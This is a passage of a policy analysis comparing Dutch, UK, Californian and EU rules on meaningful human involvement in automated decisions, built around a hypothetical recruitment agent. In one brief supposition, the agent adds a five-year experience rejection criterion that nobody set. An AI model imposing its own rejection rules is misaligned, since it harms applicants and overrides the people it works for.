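The authority published the latest version of its practical guidance on meaningful human intervention on 24 July 2025. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) gives loan and job applications as examples of decisions it applies to. The guidance followed a public consultation, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) records responses from government bodies, companies, trade associations and academics. Some respondents suggested further questions for organisations to consider when setting up human intervention.

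Such questions are useful at the design stage, when an organisation can still decide what its reviewers will see and what it will record. The guidance does not bind courts, so an organisation that follows it could still lose in court if it cannot show what happened in a particular case. The UK's ICO has also drafted criteria for judging human involvement.

### Green's objection to relying on human oversight

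The Amsterdam judgments assume that a well-informed and competent reviewer can correct an algorithm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and compared what they require of people with the evidence on what people can do. Green concluded that people are unable to perform the required oversight. Green also argues that the policies do harm by letting agencies and software vendors avoid responsibility for what their algorithms do.

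Part of the problem is workload, and training would not help a reviewer who has ten seconds for each case. According to Green's university department, the *Financial Times* cited Green's point in February 2025 that overseers have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Ford School, 2025).

Green proposes putting the burden on the institution instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide empirical evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. It could then adopt the algorithm only if the public reviewed and approved this justification through a democratic process. The Court of Appeal also demanded evidence from the organisation, but only after drivers had lost their accounts and gone to court.

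Later writing has tended to extend this criticism. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that companies can avoid the GDPR's protections merely by setting up a human review department. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, questions the assumption, now common among US policymakers, that having a person review the output is enough to preserve accountability. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, still support a role for human oversight of the AI used in public benefits, but want it to cover the whole system.

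The Amsterdam case is a partial answer to the essay in Tech Policy Press, since Uber had a review department and still lost. It is a weaker answer to Green, because the Court asked whether a real review had taken place, and such a review can still miss most of the algorithm's errors.

Green's evidence that people generally oversee algorithms badly does not show that every form of review fails. A reviewer who interviews a driver has a better chance of catching a mistake than one who looks only at a fraud score. Public approval has no obvious counterpart in a private company, but the demand for evidence would be easy to apply there. The recruitment agency, for example, could run its test with planted low scores before it lets the agent reject anyone.

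### Records that would show an approval was real

Most software for agents can log that a user clicked "approve" and when. Uber's evidence was already better than that, since it could name a team, a location and a protocol, and it still lost. An operator whose agent makes significant decisions about people would probably need to keep the following for each one:

- what the reviewer had on screen, including the material behind the agent's recommendation and not just the recommendation;
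- who the reviewer was, what training they had and whether they were allowed to reject the proposal;
- when the reviewer opened the case and when they decided, which also shows whether the approval came before the action;
- any contact with the person affected, and what the reviewer did with the answer;
- the reviewer's reasons, in their own words.

The operator would also need figures across cases, with examples of proposals that reviewers changed and their reasons. Neither kind of record can replace the other. A recruiter who overrules the agent in 15% of cases clearly affects some decisions, but that rate does not show that anyone read a particular applicant's file. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of real review, whether for a recruiter or for the users of a coding agent.

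In the recruitment example, reading all 360 applications on the rejection list at two minutes each would take the recruiter 12 hours. If the agency's own log shows that the recruiter approved the list four minutes after opening it, that proves the review was nominal. The agency's best evidence to the contrary is that the recruiter took three applicants off the list, provided it can say what the recruiter saw in their files. To begin a challenge, a rejected applicant might need to know only that the rejection arrived minutes after the application deadline and that nobody had been in touch.

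These records can also become a formality. If the software requires a reason, reviewers may paste the same sentence 300 times, or the agent may generate one for them, so the log should show whether the reviewer or the agent wrote each reason. A minimum waiting time before the "approve" button works would make the timestamps look better without making reviewers read more.

The agent in the example also deletes old applicant files in step (d). The GDPR does not allow the agency to keep personal data longer than it needs to, so some deletion is right. But those files may contain the only evidence of what the recruiter saw before approving a rejection. If the agent deletes them while a rejected applicant can still bring a claim, the agency may be unable to prove that a careful review took place.

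## The United Kingdom's test: a broad standard with criteria for human involvement

When the United Kingdom left the European Union, it kept the GDPR as a national law called the UK GDPR. Until February 2026, that law restricted automated decisions in the same way as the EU's. Organisations may now let a machine make most kinds of significant decision about people, as long as they tell those people and let them challenge the result. Whether the rules apply still depends on a broad standard. The regulator, the ICO, has drafted criteria for judging when a human's part in a decision is real.

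### Permission with safeguards

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, which took effect on 5 February 2026:

- Article 22A contains the definitions. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person.
- Article 22B restricts decisions that rely even partly on special category data, the GDPR's term for sensitive data such as information about health, ethnic origin or trade union membership.
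- Article 22C requires safeguards for every solely automated significant decision. The organisation must inform the person about the decision and enable them to comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.
- Article 22D gives ministers the power to adjust parts of these rules by regulations that Parliament must approve.

The safeguards are much the same as before. The main change is that an organisation no longer needs one of the three old exceptions (contract, law or explicit consent) unless it uses special category data. The ICO calls this a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" in the *Introduction* to its report on automated recruitment. An organisation can now rely on almost any of the general grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests if these outweigh the person's. The lawyer Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated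 decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules are not retroactive.

The Austrian credit agency KSV1870 lost its case because it met none of the three exceptions. A British agency in the same position could probably rely on legitimate interests, but it would have to give the applicant an explanation and a human review on request.

In *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its January 2026 report on agentic AI, the ICO warns that an agent may infer sensitive information and use it in a decision even when its task does not call for any. A CV might explain a gap by mentioning cancer treatment, or list a post in a trade union. If either detail affects the score that the recruitment agency's agent gives an applicant, a resulting rejection is partly based on special category data, and the agency might not know. The agency would still need either the applicant's explicit consent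 or a substantial public interest, and in the second case the decision would also have to be necessary for a contract or authorised by law.

Police forces and other law enforcement bodies follow a parallel rule in sections 50A to 50D of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which covers only decisions with an adverse legal effect or a similarly significant adverse effect. Under the general rule, a favourable decision can also be significant. The ICO's examples of legal effects include approving a visa or a benefit as well as refusing one. The narrower wording saves work, but it excludes mistakes in a person's favour, such as software wrongly clearing a suspect.

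Unlike the general rule, the police rule also lets a force withhold the safeguards if, for example, they would prejudice an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The law requires this review without a request because suspects cannot ask for a review of a decision they do not know about. An agent's operator could do the same for reversible actions, letting the agent act first and having a person check every action soon afterwards.

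### The status of the ICO's guidance

The ICO published draft guidance on the new articles on 31 March 2026 and took comments until 29 May, according to its consultation page (2026). No final version had appeared by early December. On 13 November the regulator still described its guidance on AI and ADM as "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising. By then a new body called the Information Commission, which still uses the initials ICO, had taken over the ICO's functions, as the government department DCMS announced in *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

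A code of practice with more legal weight is also due. Regulations in force since 12 May require the ICO to prepare one on AI and automated decision-making, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026). The ICO takes a statutory code into account when it enforces the law, according to Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026). Until the guidance and the code are final, the criteria show how the ICO reads the law, but their wording may change and no court has to follow them.

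### When applying a rule is not a decision

*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the central chapter of the ICO's draft, defines "decision" broadly as a conclusion or outcome that follows consideration or analysis and that may influence what happens next or engage a person's rights. A credit score like the one in the SCHUFA case would fit that definition.

Software does not make a decision when it applies a rule that a human has already set, such as when it turns away a payment card that a business has chosen not to accept. The ICO contrasts this with a lettings platform that analyses a person's letting history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour and then allows or blocks the lease. That outcome is a decision because the platform's software makes a judgement about the person.

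Employers use fixed rules of this kind in hiring. *Key findings*, another chapter of the ICO's recruitment report, describes "kill questions", which are yes-or-no questions such as whether a candidate has the right to work in the UK. Software rejects anyone who gives the wrong answer. The ICO does not consider this a decision, because the software enforces a static rule and evaluates nothing.

This makes threshold gaming possible. An employer that prefers experienced candidates but doesn't require experience could ask "Do you have five years' experience?" and automatically reject everyone who answers no. The effect on those candidates is the same as on candidates rejected for low scores, but they have no right under Article 22C to an explanation or a human review. In the ICO's favour, a person chose the question, and candidates can see what ruled them out. Equality law and the rest of the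 UK GDPR also still apply.

An employer could not get the same result by setting a pass mark. "Reject everyone below 60" is a fixed rule, but the score comes from evaluating the candidate.

Agents built on language models seldom apply a rule as mechanically as a card terminal does. Suppose the recruiter tells the agent to reject anyone with less than five years' experience. If the application form has a box for the number of years, the agent only compares two numbers. If it has to read CVs and decide whether two years of freelance work count, it is evaluating people. If the agent adds the five-year requirement itself, no human has set the rule, so the ICO's reason for excluding card payments does not apply.

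### How to judge significance

The ICO advises organisations that are unsure about a decision to consider how far it affects nine areas of a person's life: finances, employment, health, education, housing, access to essential services, reputation, behaviour and choices. Automated trust ratings, for example, can affect reputation. The ICO's example for behaviour is nudging teenagers towards unhealthy eating, and its example for choices is dynamic pricing.

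Whether a system significantly affects someone can depend on context. A video service that recommends programmes based on what a person has watched is unlikely to do so. A children's online game that profiles its players and offers each one in-game advantages to keep them playing probably does, in the ICO's view, because it manipulates their behaviour. Both systems choose what to show a user next, but the game exploits children's fear of missing out.

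The same decision can also be significant for some people and trivial for others. The ICO advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they are confident that they can tell the two groups apart. Suppose a dental clinic's agent delays 500 appointments by a week. This hardly matters for a check-up, but it matters a great deal to someone with an infected tooth. If the clinic cannot identify the urgent cases from its records, it should offer all 500 patients an explanation and a way to object.

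That advice is harder to apply to approval gates. Few of the 500 patients will object, so offering a review takes the clinic little time, but a receptionist would need hours to approve 500 changes one by one.

These examples are also the best argument for a principle-based definition. Someone drafting a list of significant decisions would include loans and jobs but probably not think of bonus items in a children's game. Adding "moving an appointment" to the list would cover thousands of harmless changes. A test based on effect can treat the same action differently depending on whom it affects. It is also harder to evade by relabelling, because calling a ranking program a "support tool" does not change what happens to the people it ranks.

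The main argument for lists is that the UK test leaves firms uncertain about which decisions it covers. A small firm can check a list in minutes, whereas under the UK test it has to judge the effect on people it may never have met. The nine areas only narrow the question, because the ICO says that a decision affecting one of them "may" be significant. Dynamic pricing, for example, covers both a 50p rise in a taxi fare and an insurance price that someone can't afford.

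Ministers could reduce the uncertainty by making regulations under Article 22D, which can declare whether a particular type of decision has a similarly significant effect and whether a particular arrangement involves a human meaningfully. The law firm Kennedys, in *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars*, advises organisations to watch for regulations defining "meaningful". Each regulation would in practice add an item to a list of specified cases, and ministers could narrow people's protection as well as widen it.

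### Five criteria for meaningful involvement

The old Article 22 did not mention meaningful involvement. Regulators and courts supplied the idea, and Article 22A has now put it into the statute. To count as meaningfully involved, according to the ICO's draft, a human should:

- assess and review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision;
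- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The list is not exhaustive, and the reviewer should apply it to every decision about a person. The organisation should also record how the human took part. It must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, because reviewers find complex profiles hard to explain or challenge.

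The ICO says the human must act before the organisation applies the decision to the person, while the organisation can still change the outcome. The ICO's guidance uses "must" for legal requirements and "should" for good practice, so the ICO treats this timing as a legal requirement and the five criteria as advice on how to comply.

Spot checks do not give a process meaningful human involvement, because the decisions that nobody checks have none. Designing the system does not count as meaningful involvement either. The designers finish their work before the system assesses a particular person, so they cannot change that person's result. The ICO also says that only entering the data does not count.

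In one example that the ICO does count as human involvement, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee who has often been late, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO does not say that the manager spoke to the employee, and none of the five criteria requires a reviewer to hear the person affected. In Amsterdam, the court accepted only one driver's dismissal as a human decision, and an interview distinguished that case from the others. A British employer could therefore satisfy the draft criteria and still have weaker evidence than Uber had for that driver.

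### The recruitment study

Between March 2025 and January 2026, the ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers about their hiring tools to test how they understood human involvement. Its report, *Recruitment rewired*, concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions, although most had told the ICO that they were not.

The ICO contacted 37 employers, some of which demonstrated their software or handed over risk assessments and privacy notices. According to the ICO, 16 of them were likely to be using automated decision-making. All 16 agreed to act on its recommendations.

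The misunderstanding was mostly about "fit scores", which rate how well a candidate suits a role. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, employers generally required hiring managers to look at the scores on a dashboard and select candidates by hand. The employers considered this enough, but they could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO also often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to open the files of low-scoring candidates.

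In one case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green and lets the hiring manager read the candidate's answers. The manager is trained to review everyone, but in practice concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO regards the red rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button. A single hiring round can therefore include human decisions about the successful candidates and automated decisions about the rest.

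The recruiter who approves a list of 360 rejections in four minutes is in the same position as this manager. Under the UK rules, the agency could either review every candidate properly or stop claiming that a human decides and provide the safeguards. The ICO tells candidates, in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), that an employer may reject applications below a set score before any recruiter sees them, if it has a valid reason and the safeguards are in place.

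The ICO found that employers who wrongly believed a human was making the decisions had not set up the required safeguards or told candidates about the automated decisions, although many had ordinary procedures for contesting a rejection.

The study does not show how common this is among British employers, because the ICO selected companies that looked likely to be using such tools, partly from case studies on the tool providers' websites, and participation was voluntary. The regulator arrived at the figure of 16 through its own assessment, without a formal audit. The study does cite a survey by the background-checking company Zinc that suggests the practice is widespread: 37% of 1,000 UK recruitment and HR professionals reported automating rejections entirely. The ICO also did not look at outcomes, so its findings cannot show whether candidates whose files a manager read received better decisions.

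### Meeting the criteria at an agent's speed and volume

A high volume of applications does not by itself make the criteria impossible to meet. The ICO describes a company that receives about 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate posts. If a trained recruiter spent five minutes on each application, the review would take 833 hours, or about 22 weeks for one full-time employee. That is a little over eight hours per hire, and a company that expects to pay each hire for several years could afford it. But the company would lose much of the time it bought the software to save. The ICO also expects meaningful human involvement at every stage, so a second automated round would need a second review.

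The safeguards take much less work. Suppose 2% of the 9,900 rejected applicants ask for human intervention and each review takes half an hour. The reviews would take 99 hours, in addition to the work of producing an explanation for every applicant. The company saves time because the other 98% do not ask, including any applicants who were rejected by mistake but did not suspect it. The ICO advises organisations to monitor how often reviewers change a decision after a challenge, because frequent changes may point to a fault in the system. If there is a fault, the company should also review the rejections of applicants who did not challenge them.

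An approval gate can hold a rejection email until the next morning without harming the applicant, but some decisions cannot wait. A bank that suspects fraud may have to freeze an account within seconds, before the money leaves, and no human can consider the customer's circumstances in that time. Decisions like this will be solely automated, and a quick review afterwards is the best protection available. The organisation usually has one month to respond to a request, and can take two more if the request is complex, which is too long for a customer who needs the account to pay rent.

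Reviewers of an agent's work will probably have more trouble with the fourth and fifth criteria than with the others. Authority is easy to grant, and people who use an agent on their own behalf have it automatically. Understanding the system's "logic" is much harder when a large language model produced the recommendation, since even its developers cannot fully trace how it produced a particular output. If that requirement is read strictly, nobody could be meaningfully involved in such a decision. The ICO's criteria for human intervention are otherwise similar, but they require the reviewer to understand only the system's outputs, limitations and risks. The final guidance could use that wording for meaningful involvement too. A recruiter can learn that a model tends to favour fluent writing and check for that without knowing how the model works internally.

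The fifth criterion requires the reviewer to look at the material behind the recommendation. For a scoring tool, that material is an application and a set of answers. An agent may have searched a database, read several websites and summarised what it found before proposing anything, so the reviewer has to check whether the summary is accurate and whether the agent left anything out. Five minutes may be enough to review the application but not to check everything the agent read about the applicant.

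Many operators would prefer to check a sample of decisions. If the company in the ICO's example reviewed 5% of its 10,000 applications, the other 9,500 decisions would still be solely automated. The sample would help estimate the error rate, and the ICO wants employers to test regularly for bias (*Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process*, 2026), but the company would still have to provide the safeguards.

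### Agents and spending limits

The ICO's January 2026 report on agentic AI covers automated decisions only briefly. The ICO expects developers to build such decisions into agents as they try to automate more complex tasks. Organisations that use agents to make decisions about people would need to consider the effects on those people, how to tell them about the automation, how they can contest a decision and how a human can intervene effectively. The ICO also warns that because agents need to take more actions and make more decisions to reach a goal, humans could have fewer opportunities to step in and correct a mistake.

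In the report's clearest example of an approval gate, a person could authorise an agent to make purchases up to a certain amount and require it to ask permission above that. The ICO adds that users could have an agent block illegal purchases automatically, and that organisations could make it ask before opening certain personal information. The ICO presents these as controls that many agents already offer. In the closing chapter, *Next steps*, the ICO says that readers should not treat the report as guidance or as a statement of the regulator's expectations.

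A spending limit is easy to enforce because software only has to compare two numbers. But it has little to do with whether a decision is significant for someone else, since the recruitment agency's agent can reject 360 people without spending anything. The agency's €100 limit is weak even as a control on spending, because it applies to each purchase, not to the total. A €100 limit for the whole task would have stopped the agent at the second €80 advertisement.

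A permission request for personal information would come earlier. If the agent had to ask before searching the applicant database, the recruiter might notice that the search would exclude everyone with less than five years' experience. This would work only if the request showed the search terms, since a request for "access to applicant records" would look routine.

The ICO doubts whether organisations will be able to monitor a growing number of agents, and suggests they may have to rely on supervisor agents, which are AI systems that monitor other AI systems. A supervisor agent could catch errors that a tired reviewer would miss, but only a human's involvement counts under Article 22A. If the supervisor agent picked out 30 of the 360 rejections for the recruiter to examine, the other 330 would remain solely automated, as they would under a spot check.

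On 8 October 2026 the regulator opened a call for evidence on agentic AI that covers these problems, and its official Richard Nevinson said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance", according to Stan (2026) in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*. In *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (2026), Rijo counts five requests about automated decision-making, including one on how logging can support decisions that an agent makes in several stages. A log of the recruitment agent's emails would show that it rejected 360 people, but the agency would also need a record of the searches and scores to find out which step determined each person's outcome.

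## California and the EU AI Act: covered decisions named in a list

The European Union's AI Act and the rules from California's privacy regulator both list the categories they cover, such as hiring and lending. A company can check its software against these lists, whereas the UK test requires it to judge how far a decision affects someone's life. California's rules give rights to the person the decision is about, while the AI Act mainly regulates the AI system, through duties on its developer and the organisation that uses it.

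### Five kinds of decision in California

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) writes the detailed rules under the California Consumer Privacy Act, a 2018 state law that binds larger businesses but not government bodies or many non-profits. The final text, the CPPA's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), regulates "automated decisionmaking technology" (ADMT) when a business uses it to make a significant decision. A decision is significant if it results in the provision or denial of one of the following:

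- **Financial or lending services**, such as loans, bank accounts, money transfers and instalment plans.
- **Housing**, whether permanent or temporary.
- **Education**, meaning admission, qualifications, suspension and expulsion.
- **Work**, meaning hiring, pay, promotion, demotion, suspension and dismissal, and the allocation of tasks to employees.
- **Healthcare services.**

The rules cover no other decision, however serious its effects. They expressly exclude advertising to a consumer and refusing someone housing solely because it is occupied or the payment failed.

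Even a listed decision is covered only if the technology replaces human decisionmaking or "substantially" replaces it. The word suggests a matter of degree, but the definition makes it a yes-or-no question: technology substantially replaces human decisionmaking when the business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. For human involvement to count, the reviewer must:

- know how to interpret and use the output;
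- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

These requirements resemble the ICO's draft criteria, but they are part of a binding regulation and do not require the reviewer to hear from the person affected. A recruiter who approves 360 rejections in four minutes, or two-thirds of a second per applicant, would fail the second requirement.

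A bank employee who reads every file could meet all three requirements and still refuse 98% of applicants with low scores. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the score itself could count as the decision because the employee relies on it so heavily. In California, the rules would not cover the scoring software because of the employee's review.

The definition of ADMT leaves out calculators, databases and spreadsheets unless they replace human decisionmaking. An employer that sets up a spreadsheet to reject applicants below a certain score is therefore using ADMT. The CPPA's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the agency wanted businesses to know they could not avoid the rules by using ordinary software in this way.

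### What Californians can ask for

The CPPA requires businesses to give people a notice before using ADMT on them. The notice must state the specific purpose, explain how the technology produces its output and describe how the business would decide without the technology. It must also explain how the business uses the output to decide. This explanation may include the role of a human who takes part without meeting the three requirements. People can later ask how the technology processed their information and how the business used the output.

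They can also opt out of ADMT, with three exceptions. The first applies if the business lets them appeal to a human who considers their evidence and can overturn the decision. The second covers hiring and admissions, if the business uses the technology only to assess how well a person would perform and it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The third covers the allocation of work and pay, on similar conditions.

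If the recruitment agency's agent scores applicants in a way that meets the conditions of the hiring exception, an applicant in California would get the notice and could ask for an explanation, but could not opt out or insist on a human appeal. A British applicant rejected in the same way could obtain human intervention. California lists hiring as a significant decision but gives applicants less protection than borrowers, who must have either the opt-out or the appeal.

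The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the ADMT duties, even if they were already using the technology. The CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) gives the same compliance date. Some businesses must also assess the privacy risks of what they do and report to the agency by April 2028 on the assessments they carry out in 2026 and 2027.

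### How the California rules became narrower

In 2023 the agency proposed covering any system that facilitated human decisionmaking "in whole or in part", according to the National Law Review. The CPPA's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (November 2024) narrowed this to technology that replaced human decisionmaking or "substantially facilitated" it. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, explains that technology would have substantially facilitated a human's decision if its output was a key factor in that decision. The draft's example was a score that a reviewer used as a primary factor. That wording would have covered SCHUFA's score even if bank staff had considered each application.

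CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, objected that the draft conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions. The think tank TechFreedom (2025) argued that the definition covered "virtually all software" and turned a privacy law into an AI law.

Another commenter argued, in comments published by the CPPA, that "automated decisionmaking" was a European term for decisions based solely on automated processing, so California's statute could not cover decisions that technology only assisted. The SCHUFA ruling weakens this argument, because it had by then extended the European term to some credit scores.

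Some civil society groups thought the draft was too easy to avoid. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) warned that businesses would interpret "key factor" and "primary factor" narrowly. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) asked the agency to clarify what "substantially facilitate" meant and which decisions resulted in "access to" a listed service.

In April 2025 staff gave the agency's board five options for shortening the list of decisions (CPPA, 2025). The board could delete insurance, criminal justice or the allocation of work, delete or narrow essential goods and services (such as groceries, medicine and fuel), or delete or replace the phrase "access to". The agency eventually removed all of these except the allocation of work, which it limited to employees.

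Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom had urged caution to avoid stifling the AI industry. After the April meeting, Newsom wrote that he was pleased the board had told staff to narrow the rules. The May 2025 revision replaced "substantially facilitate" with "substantially replace". According to the law firm Kilpatrick, it also removed separate opt-out rights over workplace and educational profiling, profiling in public places, the training of ADMT and some advertising.

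The CPPA cut categories mainly to "simplify implementation for businesses at this time". It said it changed the definition of ADMT in response to comments asking for closer alignment with other jurisdictions, and to focus on the riskier use, in which no human is involved. The agency did not say that automated decisions about insurance or groceries were harmless, and it may reconsider both definitions later.

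The agency also called its new list consistent with the GDPR and the Colorado Privacy Act, which is hard to accept for the deleted categories. The GDPR has no closed list, and Colorado's definition includes the categories California removed, which are insurance, criminal justice and essential goods or services.

Reactions to the revision were similarly divided. The National Law Review reported that Jennifer Urban, chair of the CPPA, described the rules as "cut to the bone", and that the changes were said to save businesses 83% of the cost of the earlier draft. In a letter published by the CPPA, the software industry group BSA thanked the agency for the narrower definition.

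Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* predicted that companies would claim human monitoring that existed "in name only". The three requirements for human involvement partly address this, because a reviewer who only signs does not meet them. But the business itself first judges whether its reviewer meets them, and if it decides so, it sends no notice. The people affected then have little reason to suspect that software was involved.

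The board adopted the rules on 24 July 2025, and the state's Office of Administrative Law approved them on 22 September, according to the CPPA's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT), and Insurance*.

### What Annex III covers

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Its strictest rules for permitted systems apply to those it calls "high-risk", which include systems for the uses listed in Annex III. The Annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The table compares the Annex with the two versions of California's list.

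| Subject | California, 2024 draft | California, final rules | AI Act, Annex III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Covered | Covered | Checks on individuals' creditworthiness, except to detect fraud |
| Jobs | Covered | Covered, but allocation of work only for employees | Covered, including targeted job advertisements |
| Education | Covered | Covered | Covered, including software that watches for cheating in tests |
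| Healthcare | Covered | Covered | Eligibility for public healthcare, and emergency triage |
| Housing | Covered | Covered | Only as part of public assistance |
| Insurance | Covered | Removed | Life and health insurance only |
| Criminal justice | Covered | Removed | Certain uses by police and courts |
| Essential goods, such as groceries | Covered | Removed | Not covered |

In step (c), the recruitment agency's agent buys job advertisements. If it also uses AI to choose who sees them, that use is on the EU's list, while California expressly excludes advertising. An older worker who never sees an advertisement cannot apply, so the EU has a reason to include targeting. But that person has not been refused anything, and a business could hardly notify everyone who did not see its advertisement.

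Human review also has a different effect under the two laws. In California, a technology is not ADMT if human involvement is adequate. Under the AI Act, a system for evaluating job applicants remains on the high-risk list even if a recruiter reads every application.

### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A system can fall within Annex III and still not be high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

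- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type.
- It improves the result of work a human has already completed, for example by polishing the language of a letter.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a human properly reviews it. A check on whether a teacher has graded inconsistently is one example.
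- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as translating or indexing application files.

The fourth condition could have become a large loophole, since almost any score can be called preparation for someone else's decision, as SCHUFA argued. The AI Act limits this loophole by always treating an Annex III system as high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling, defined as in the GDPR, includes scoring people and predicting their behaviour. A tool that ranks job applicants therefore cannot use the exemption, even if its ranking has little influence on the recruiter, though a tool that only translates their CVs can.

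The provider, usually the company that developed the system, decides whether the exemption applies and needs no prior approval. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires the provider to document its assessment and register the system in an EU database before putting the system on the market. National authorities can ask for the documentation, examine the system and order the provider to comply. They can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

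The provider has to make this assessment before it knows how customers will use the system. One recruiter might use CV summaries for convenience, while another might read only the summaries. The rule on profiling avoids this problem for scores because it depends on what the software does, not on how heavily people rely on it. Summaries are harder to classify. The exemption may apply if the software only shortens the text, but software that adds "lacks leadership experience" is evaluating the candidate.

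An organisation using a general-purpose agent takes on the provider's duties if it changes the agent's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. A recruitment agency may therefore become the provider if it tells a general office agent to score applicants and the agent's developer did not intend that use. Scoring applicants is profiling, so the exemption from high-risk status would not apply.

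### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the organisation using it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

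- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

The organisation using the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, under Article 26.

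These rules don't generally require a human to approve each decision. Article 14 comes close only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. For other systems, a supervisor who can see problems and stop the software might be enough. Article 22 of the GDPR still governs whether the software may reject a person with no human involved.

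The EU AI Act's mention of automation bias goes further than California's requirements, under which a reviewer could analyse a file honestly and still give the score too much weight. But making reviewers aware of the bias will help only modestly if Green is right that people generally cannot perform the oversight that policies require. A provider could do more by hiding the agent's score until the recruiter has recorded an opinion, though the Act does not require this.

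These duties do not apply yet, so no court or regulator has had to decide how Article 14 applies to a particular high-risk system in use. The AI part of the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery. This amendment is separate from the proposal to change Article 22.

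### The case for and against lists

Predictability is the best argument for a list. An online shop whose software chooses discounts can tell from California's list that it is not making a significant decision. Under the UK test, it would have to consider how much its pricing affects customers. A rejected job applicant benefits too, because "hiring" is on the list and the applicant does not have to prove that the rejection was serious.

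Lists are also easier to turn into software. A developer can program an agent to stop before it rejects a job applicant, but cannot write a simple rule that detects a "similarly significant effect". Applying the list still takes some judgement, because a rejection reaches the software as a request to send an email. The developer can avoid that problem by holding every email to an applicant for approval, but this also holds up invitations and directions to the office.

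Compliance should also cost less with a list than with a principle, because a business can quickly rule out most of its systems. The 83% saving in California is not good evidence for this, because the earlier draft also had a list and the saving came from covering less.

The main weakness of a list is that it can cover one decision and omit another with the same effect. California's list omits the matching of self-employed drivers with passengers, which the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated as significant in the Uber and Ola cases. California law treats most app-based drivers as independent contractors, and the agency included the allocation of work only for employees. The list still covers decisions about these drivers' pay, but not about how many rides they receive.

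No entry in Annex III clearly covers a private landlord's software that rejects a tenant because of ratings from previous landlords, unless the software also evaluates creditworthiness. Yet being refused a home can matter more than being refused a credit card.

Both lists also cover trivial cases. California's includes allocating work to employees, so it covers hotel software that uses staff records to decide which cleaner does the third floor and which does the fourth. The hotel can probably refuse an opt-out, but it must still give its cleaners a notice and, on request, an explanation. Under Annex III, a recruitment tool that predicts which interview times candidates are likely to keep would probably be high-risk, even if every candidate could choose another time, because predicting behaviour is profiling.

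Lists also become outdated, and updating them takes time. California invited the first comments on these rules in February 2023 and adopted them more than two years later. The European Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law, but only if they fall within the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. It could perhaps add tenant screening as an essential private service. Adding a harmful use outside those areas would require new legislation.

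A list gives companies a reason to describe a system as something not on it. A provider might call a ranking tool "document search", or an employer might call a dismissal "ending platform access". Relabelling also happens under principles, and the ICO found employers describing automated rejections as human decisions. But the effect on the person still counts under a principle, whatever the label, whereas a list may let the category decide the case. New York City's hiring law provides some evidence of how employers respond when they decide for themselves whether a system is covered.

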